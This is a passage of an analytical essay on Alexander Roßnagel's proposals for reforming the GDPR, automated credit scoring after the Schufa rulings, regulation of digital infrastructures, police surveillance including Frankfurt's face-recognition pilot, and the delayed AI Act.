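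Several smaller amendments would strengthen other rights:

| Subject | Present rule and gap | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Controllers must inform people when they collect data, but many describe every conceivable use in one long notice, sometimes years earlier | Inform people at each collection, and only about the processing now planned |
| Recipients | Controllers may name the recipients of data or only categories such as "partners" | Name every recipient they can identify, and keep a log of transfers |
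| Consent | After someone withdraws consent, a company may try to continue on another legal ground | Rely on consent or on another ground, never on both |
| Contracts | The GDPR does not expressly stop a contract from limiting people's rights | Forbid contracts to exclude or limit rights such as access, deletion and objection |

In January 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the European Court of Justice largely settled whether people can find out who has received their data. Anyone who asks a company for their data can also demand the names of the recipients, unless the company cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. The judgment did not require the log that Roßnagel and Geminn wanted, so a company with poor records may still be unable to answer.

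### A refused loan

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan, and a credit agency sends the bank a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. The clerk refuses because the score is too low, without looking at anything else.

On a literal reading, Article 22 gives her little protection. The bank can say that a human made the decision, and the agency can say that it only supplied a number. European supervisory authorities had already rejected the bank's argument in guidelines that required more than a token human role, but guidelines do not bind courts. When she asks for reasons, the bank does not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency refuses to explain, citing trade secrets.

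She would also face difficulties if the bank's computer had refused her without a clerk's involvement. Article 22 would then apply, but it has an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. If the bank could rely on that exception, she could still give her view, contest the result and demand that a person review the case. The article does not expressly give her a right to an explanation, and legal commentators disagreed about whether it implied such a right.

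Roßnagel and Geminn would delete the word "solely" from Article 22, so a bank could no longer avoid the rule on automated decisions by having a clerk sign them. They would also delete the contract exception. The bank would then need either a statute permitting the procedure or the explicit consent of the person concerned. If that person complained, the bank would have to explain its main reasons and, where possible, say what would have led to a different result. A new paragraph would allow scores only if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the data used were relevant to the prediction.

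The weak point is consent, because a woman who needs the loan will agree to almost any procedure. Roßnagel and Geminn themselves criticise companies for exploiting such dependence. A bank could stop relying on the contract exception and ask customers to tick a consent box instead. Roßnagel and Geminn also argue that a higher price or a nuisance from personalised advertising should be enough to trigger Article 22, but their draft still requires a significant effect, so a shop that charged one customer a few euros more for a pram might fall outside the article.

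The European Court of Justice decided a very similar case on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after Schufa, Germany's largest credit agency, gave it negative information about her. Schufa told her her score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the individual factors and their weights. She complained to the Hessian data protection authority, which rejected her complaint on 3 June 2020. She then sued the state of Hesse in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the European court.

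Michael Ronellenfitsch headed the authority when it made the contested decision. A few weeks later, in July 2020, Roßnagel and Geminn signed the preface to a book that called for better protection in exactly this situation. Roßnagel took over the authority nine months after the decision and inherited the case.

The court ruled that the agency makes an automated decision when it calculates the score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise people could not get the information they need, because the lender lacks it and the agency would not have to provide it. Roßnagel and colleagues had used almost the same test in 2019, when they described a decision as automated if the score was decisive for the contract. However, they attributed the decision to the bank rather than the agency.

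The ruling gives the woman in the example much of what the amendment promised. The agency can hardly use the contract exception, since she has no contract with it. It needs her consent or a valid statute, and the court relayed serious doubts about whether Germany's scoring provision was valid. But the result depends on how much weight the bank gives the score. If the clerk really examines her income and treats the score as one of several factors, the agency's calculation may fall outside Article 22. The amendment would still have covered the bank's decision if it significantly affected her.

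The court's judgment of 27 February 2025 on the Austrian credit check addressed the missing explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that a complex formula would not be enough to explain such a result. The credit agency could instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. This closely resembles the explanation that Roßnagel and Geminn had proposed. The agency can also no longer refuse an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets.

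### Replies and reform

In its evaluation of the GDPR, published on 24 June 2020, the Commission praised the law for strengthening individual rights and serving as a model worldwide, but criticised member states for using the opening clauses too generously and underfunding some authorities. In Forum Privatheit's *Die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung muss mit den technischen Herausforderungen Schritt halten* (2020), Roßnagel objected that the Commission had reviewed how others applied the law but not the text itself. He complained that it had taken up no proposals on artificial intelligence, facial recognition or blockchain and had promised only to look into relief for smaller companies.

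The Commission's caution was defensible. After two years the courts had interpreted few of the disputed clauses, and an early revision would have reopened every compromise in the law, including those that protect consumers. In the later judgments on recipients, scores and explanations, judges repaired some defects without new wording. But these rulings took years and depended on individuals willing to sue, and judges cannot impose duties on manufacturers that the law does not contain.

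Other critics want to change the GDPR to make data easier to use. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent compared with their American competitors. Germany's 2025 coalition agreement calls for exempting non-commercial activities, small and medium-sized companies and low-risk processing from the regulation. Roßnagel had also complained that garden clubs and global corporations faced the same requirements. However, he wanted duties to depend on risk, and a small company that sells location data can do great harm.

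None of the 33 amendments had entered the GDPR by November 2025, when the Commission proposed rewriting parts of the regulation in its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The package contained one idea close to Roßnagel and Geminn's, a lighter duty to inform people in simple relationships that involve little data. But Roßnagel and Geminn would abolish the contract exception in Article 22, while the Commission wanted to clarify that a company could use it even if a human could have made the decision instead.

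The proposal also narrowed the definition of personal data and confirmed that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. Both changes needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. The AI clause abandoned strict technology neutrality, as Roßnagel had long demanded. However, he had wanted specific rules to add protection where a technology creates special risks, while this clause would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

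In February 2024, Germany's previous government responded to the Schufa judgment with a bill that would have permitted scoring under new conditions, including a ban on agencies using home addresses or data from social networks. The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early in 2025.

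## Regulating AI, digital infrastructures and surveillance

Roßnagel's approach to regulating technology begins with design, because nobody has to forbid, pursue or punish what a system cannot do. In a small example from 2025, several people complained to his authority that Hessian police officers had photographed their identity cards with smartphones during checks. The officers had scanned the cards, as Roßnagel explains in his annual report, *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (Der Hessische Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2025). The officer selects the type of document, and the app shows a frame of the right size. Character recognition then reads only certain text fields and enters them in the record of the check. The app takes no photograph and leaves no data on the phone.

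With an ordinary camera app, the police would need a rule against keeping pictures and someone to inspect the phones. The scanning app makes both unnecessary. But it does not affect whether the officer had grounds for the check or how long the police keep the record. The people concerned also could not see how the app worked, since scanning looks just like taking a photograph.

### Where design fails

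Most organisations buy finished software and cannot set its requirements. Yet Article 25 of the GDPR makes them, as controllers, responsible for data protection by design. In the annual report, Roßnagel argues that manufacturers could usually meet this duty far more easily and cheaply than millions of their customers. In December 2025 the German data protection authorities again called for the GDPR to make manufacturers responsible. The state authorities also want the federal commissioner to advise providers of infrastructure-like services on design and to represent all the authorities when technical standards are drawn up.

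Without such a duty, a regulator has to negotiate. In November 2022 the German authorities found seven faults in Microsoft's standard data protection terms and concluded that customers could not prove they were using Microsoft 365 lawfully. Roßnagel negotiated with the company from July 2024 to November 2025. Microsoft revised the terms for public bodies, explained its processing in more detail and supplied material to help customers with their documentation. It now also processes almost all personal data within the European Economic Area. He concluded in his report that organisations in Hesse can use the service lawfully if they follow his recommendations.

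Roßnagel did not technically examine the individual services, so his conclusion rests largely on Microsoft's promises and explanations. These offer weaker protection than a system that cannot misuse the data. Still, the negotiations achieved more than telling thousands of offices to stop using software they depend on would have.

Once a developer has trained a large language model on personal data, nobody can easily look up, correct or delete a single fact in it. The German authorities consider retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) a partial remedy. RAG connects the model to a separate collection of documents. The system converts the documents and the user's question into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The model then uses these passages to write the answer.

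If a passage contains a wrong date of birth, the office can correct it in the document. It may also be able to use a smaller model on its own computers. But this does not settle whether the developer was allowed to train the model on personal data. Roßnagel's staff wrote their chapter on RAG with the help of a RAG system that the Hessian administration was testing.

Design is least likely to work where the provider earns its money from the data. Microsoft can move its processing to Europe and still sell office software, but a company that depends on personalised advertising would lose part of its income if it stopped building profiles.

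### Infrastructures and the choice between yes and no

Roßnagel dealt with this conflict in an introduction he wrote with Michael Friedewald, Christian Geminn and Murat Karaboga. *Freiheit in digitalen Infrastrukturen* (Friedewald, Roßnagel and colleagues, 2025) defines infrastructures as networked systems of technology and social practice that reliably offer everyone the same services. It includes search engines, social media and cloud services alongside familiar examples such as roads and water pipes. Such systems make freedom possible, but people also come to depend on them.

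They argue that an infrastructure needs personal data to function and cannot adapt its processing to millions of different consents. Individual self-determination is therefore reduced to accepting or refusing digital life as a whole. For many people, refusing is not realistic, especially where service counters or paper forms have disappeared. They compare this to the German rule that can require households to connect to and use the public sewer.

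The providers then turn the data into profiles, sell users' attention and try to influence behaviour. They use the profits to buy possible competitors and to control everything from hardware to research centres. Language models add to this power because the same companies have the money, computing capacity and data to train them. Other developers have to build on these companies' models and adapt them to fields such as medicine or public administration.

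According to the authors, EU law misses much of this. The GDPR regulates individual controllers and processing operations, so an authority can examine whether a company may use location data for an advertisement, but not what it means for a society to depend on that company. The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, mainly covers individual products and deals with infrastructures at most indirectly, for example through risk assessments. The authors still call these laws, together with the EU's acts on digital services and digital markets, sensible first steps, but leave open whether they will be enough. They also see enforcement as difficult because global providers often put their own terms above European law and the US government threatens economic retaliation.

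Even when a digital service is infrastructure, users' choice need not be limited to yes or no. A messaging service needs a recipient's address to deliver a message, but it does not need an advertising profile. Users could refuse the profile and keep the service if the law required the provider to offer that choice. Much of the pressure to say yes therefore comes from the business model.

The claim about language models also needs qualification. Friedewald and colleagues name Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as the dominant providers. They leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of such models. Both have relied on the large cloud companies for computing power, which supports the argument about infrastructure. But anyone with suitable hardware can run openly available models, and the advice on RAG from Roßnagel's authority relies on this.

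The most ambitious proposal by Friedewald and colleagues is to bind the providers to fundamental rights. These rights traditionally protect citizens against the state, but the Federal Constitutional Court has also applied them, to varying degrees, to private companies that control important spaces or services. Under the proposal, a provider's obligation would grow with society's dependence on its service and with the service's effect on people's rights, and could eventually equal the state's. The constitution would then take precedence over a platform's community rules. The providers could still invoke their own rights to property and to conduct a business, but these would carry less weight.

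Courts can apply this idea most easily to single decisions. In 2019, for example, the Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore a far-right party's page until the European election but left the underlying question open. Courts would find it much harder to tell a company how to rebuild a recommendation system. The proposal would strengthen users' position in disputes, but legislators and technical authorities would still have to specify the system's design.

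Kai von Lewinski, a law professor at the University of Passau, criticises data protection law as too individualistic because it focuses on the person it protects. Roßnagel agrees that individual consent cannot control a system on which everyone depends, but his criticism in the 2025 introduction concerns the law's focus on the single controller and the single operation. He keeps individual self-determination as the standard and adds a social purpose to it. In the preface to the annual report, he writes that data protection is also an aim of the social order and that supervisors should even out imbalances of power.

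A purely individual right gives people who refuse consent little protection when many others agree to something that harms them. If a million customers let an insurer analyse their driving, the insurer can also draw conclusions about those who refused. Roßnagel's approach could justify limits on the analysis itself, but he would have to explain when the interests of society override the valid consent of a million customers.

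### Alternatives to the large providers

After the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats formed a federal government in December 2021, Roßnagel, Geminn and colleagues (2022) examined the coalition agreement in *Mehr Fortschritt wagen* and proposed ways to carry it out. They supported a European path between the digital capitalism of American companies and the Chinese surveillance state. Europe could follow this path, they argued, only with technological sovereignty, meaning the actual freedom to shape digitalisation according to its own values.

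This did not require Europe to build everything itself. Depending on the field, it might be enough to run foreign software on European computers, have European firms maintain it, or place a trustee between the foreign provider and the data. Customers would also need to know what a system does and be able to judge its risks. They argued that the state should use its purchasing power by requiring compliance with the European Court of Justice's 2020 Schrems II judgment in every tender. That judgment had struck down the EU's data transfer arrangement with the United States because American authorities had excessive access to the data and Europeans had no effective legal remedy.

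The authors also wanted the government to examine whether large platforms could be obliged to release anonymised data for public purposes, such as health or transport research. This would weaken the platforms' exclusive control, but people might later be re-identified with the help of other data sets, so the authors wanted additional safeguards, such as limits on passing the data on. They supported the coalition's plan to punish unlawful re-identification, with exceptions for security researchers. In the introduction to the later conference volume *Data Sharing*, Friedewald, Roßnagel and colleagues (2024) stressed that sharing data can strengthen those who are already powerful or help to control them, depending on the law and on how the sharing system is built.

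Practice has since moved away from the strict position on American technology. In July 2023 the European Commission approved a new framework for data transfers to the United States. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and an appeal is pending. Roßnagel cites the framework as one reason he could accept Microsoft 365, but in the same annual report he doubts that the United States still ensures adequate protection under President Trump. Without the framework, his conclusion on Microsoft would lose part of its basis.

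### Four demands on surveillance

The 2022 paper also dealt with state power, starting with the overall account of surveillance laws that the coalition had promised. The idea comes from the Constitutional Court's judgment on data retention, which required legislators to consider all existing data collections before adding another. A camera, a passenger database and a telephone record may each seem tolerable, but together they leave a person hardly any unobserved space. Roßnagel and colleagues recommended starting with federal law and using a list of criteria. They warned against calculations that would give a false impression of objectivity. The government commissioned the study from a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg only around the beginning of 2024. The coalition collapsed that November without turning the results into law.

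The second demand was to repeal the German rules on data retention, which obliged telecommunications companies to store everyone's connection data in case the police needed them later. Courts had already blocked the rules from being applied. The authors accepted "quick freeze", in which a company preserves particular data only once there is a specific suspicion. They predicted that the European Court of Justice would reject the German rules, and it did in September 2022. The coalition never enacted quick freeze, and its successor agreed in 2025 to make companies store internet addresses for three months. A 2024 judgment improved that plan's prospects by allowing general storage of such addresses, provided that nobody can use the stored data to build detailed profiles of people's private lives.

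Third, the authors wanted strict limits on software that the state uses to secretly access phones and computers. They would allow its use only against concrete dangers to life, liberty or the existence of the state, with a judge's order and later notification of the person concerned. They wanted the same conditions to apply when investigators get data from a cloud provider instead. They also pointed out that the software depends on security flaws, and that flaws the police leave open also expose hospitals and power companies to criminals.

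The coalition did not complete its planned reform of the federal police law. In June 2025 the Constitutional Court barred investigators from using such software to monitor communications for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. The coalition formed that year still promised to let the federal police monitor communications on the device itself, where encryption offers no protection.

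The fourth demand covered biometric surveillance and social scoring, the automated rating of people's behaviour. The authors considered a ban on state scoring too narrow because platforms also have the necessary data, and recommended banning all automated evaluation of social behaviour. The AI Act has prohibited social scoring by public bodies and companies since February 2025, but only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated context. This is narrower than the ban the authors wanted. On biometric identification, the Act combines a ban with exceptions for the police, which Hesse has used.

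### Face recognition in Frankfurt

Since July 2025 the Frankfurt police have been testing real-time remote biometric identification in the district around the main railway station. Software compares the faces of passers-by with those of people the police are looking for. Hessian law allows this to avert a terrorist threat, and to find missing people or certain victims, such as those of kidnapping or human trafficking. The police must limit each operation to the time and place strictly necessary and obtain a judge's order. In an emergency they can begin without one, but must apply for confirmation within 24 hours. The emergency order lapses unless a judge confirms it within three days. If a judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results.

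The police had to consult Roßnagel before starting the pilot. The consultation gave him a short period to make recommendations and did not involve a full examination of the documents. He found no decisive objections under data protection law, but commented on the impact assessment, public notices, logging, deletion and access rights, among other things. His opinion applies only to the pilot. In the annual report, he insists that the police systematically identify open questions and evaluate the answers before any regular operation.

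In 2022 his position had been much stricter. Roßnagel and colleagues wrote that governments should refrain from such high-risk uses even if EU law did not completely exclude them. They warned that small error rates would have large effects at busy transport hubs, which are similar to the district around Frankfurt's station. If cameras compared 100,000 faces a day and wrongly matched one in 10,000, ten innocent people would come under suspicion daily. They also warned that the systems make more mistakes with groups that already face discrimination.

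Roßnagel was already commissioner when he co-wrote that paper, so a change of office cannot explain the difference. But the tasks differed, because the paper advised a new federal government on what the law should be, whereas in the consultation he had to assess the pilot under a law that the Hessian parliament had already passed. That law also permits less than the blanket surveillance that the 2022 paper warned against most strongly. Even so, the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past to find one person, and the police are building up the equipment and experience for wider use. The main test of his position is therefore the evaluation he requested, which would need to publish the number of faces scanned, correct matches and false alarms. Without these figures, nobody can judge whether the searches justify the intrusion.

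His control over the individual searches is limited because judges authorise them. A judge sees the reasons for one search but is less likely to notice if, across many searches, the software fails more often for one group. Someone has to examine the system as a whole. The overall account of surveillance laws was meant to address the same problem.

### The AI Act and its later dates

The AI Act bans some practices and imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or policing. Roßnagel and colleagues supported this approach in 2022, while the Act was still a draft. They objected to the coalition's wish to avoid advance regulation that might hinder innovation, because a risk-based law has to set conditions before anyone uses the systems. They also expected the state to react too late to new kinds of AI, and wanted researchers and independent bodies to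 help identify the risks.

As commissioner, Roßnagel has concentrated on what the Act leaves open. He argues that it regulates AI as a product but does not settle whether a public authority may use AI for a given task. This somewhat overstates the distinction, because the Act also bans certain uses and places duties on organisations that deploy high-risk systems. But he is right that it generally provides no legal basis for processing personal data. A company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests to train a model, but under the GDPR, authorities cannot rely on this ground when performing their public tasks.

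He therefore asked the Hessian parliament for a specific law permitting authorities to train and use AI, with anonymised or pseudonymised data wherever possible. He also suggested considering a right from Schleswig-Holstein, where people have a month to demand that a human review a decision based on AI. Someone refused a housing benefit by software could then demand a review without first proving a fault in the model. A parliamentary committee rejected the Green party's bill that had prompted his comments, but he still considers such rules necessary.

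Roßnagel also opposes the federal government's plan for supervision under the AI Act. The Act assigns high-risk systems in areas such as policing and justice to the data protection authorities, but the government's bill assigns them to the Federal Network Agency. Two authorities would then examine the same police system, one under the AI Act and the other under data protection law. The argument against double supervision is sound, though Roßnagel has an institutional interest in it. His office is already overloaded. It received 6,070 complaints in 2025, 58 percent more than the year before, without additional staff, and could take on the work only with more money.

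In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed much of what these authorities are supposed to supervise. Parliament approved an amendment to the AI Act on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the law firm Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for high-risk systems in sensitive fields such as policing, employment and credit now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

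The ban on real-time biometric identification and the conditions for its exceptions still apply. But the Frankfurt pilot can continue for another 16 months without having to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Roßnagel had referred the police to the Act's future requirements in his consultation. Until they apply, protection has to come more from data protection law, the Hessian statute and his recommendations.

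Roßnagel signed his annual report in February 2026, four months before the final votes. In it he commented on the GDPR part of the reform package. He noted that a proposed article on AI would apply only to private bodies, so Hesse would still need its own rules for public authorities.

His earlier positions support arguments both for and against the delay. He demanded conditions before high-risk systems come into use, and every postponement lets more of them into offices and police stations first. But he also counts unclear rules among the harmful kinds of bureaucracy, and the technical standards specifying how manufacturers could comply were not ready in time. A delay limited to finishing those standards would fit his approach, provided public authorities did not use the extra time to introduce systems they would later find too expensive to change.
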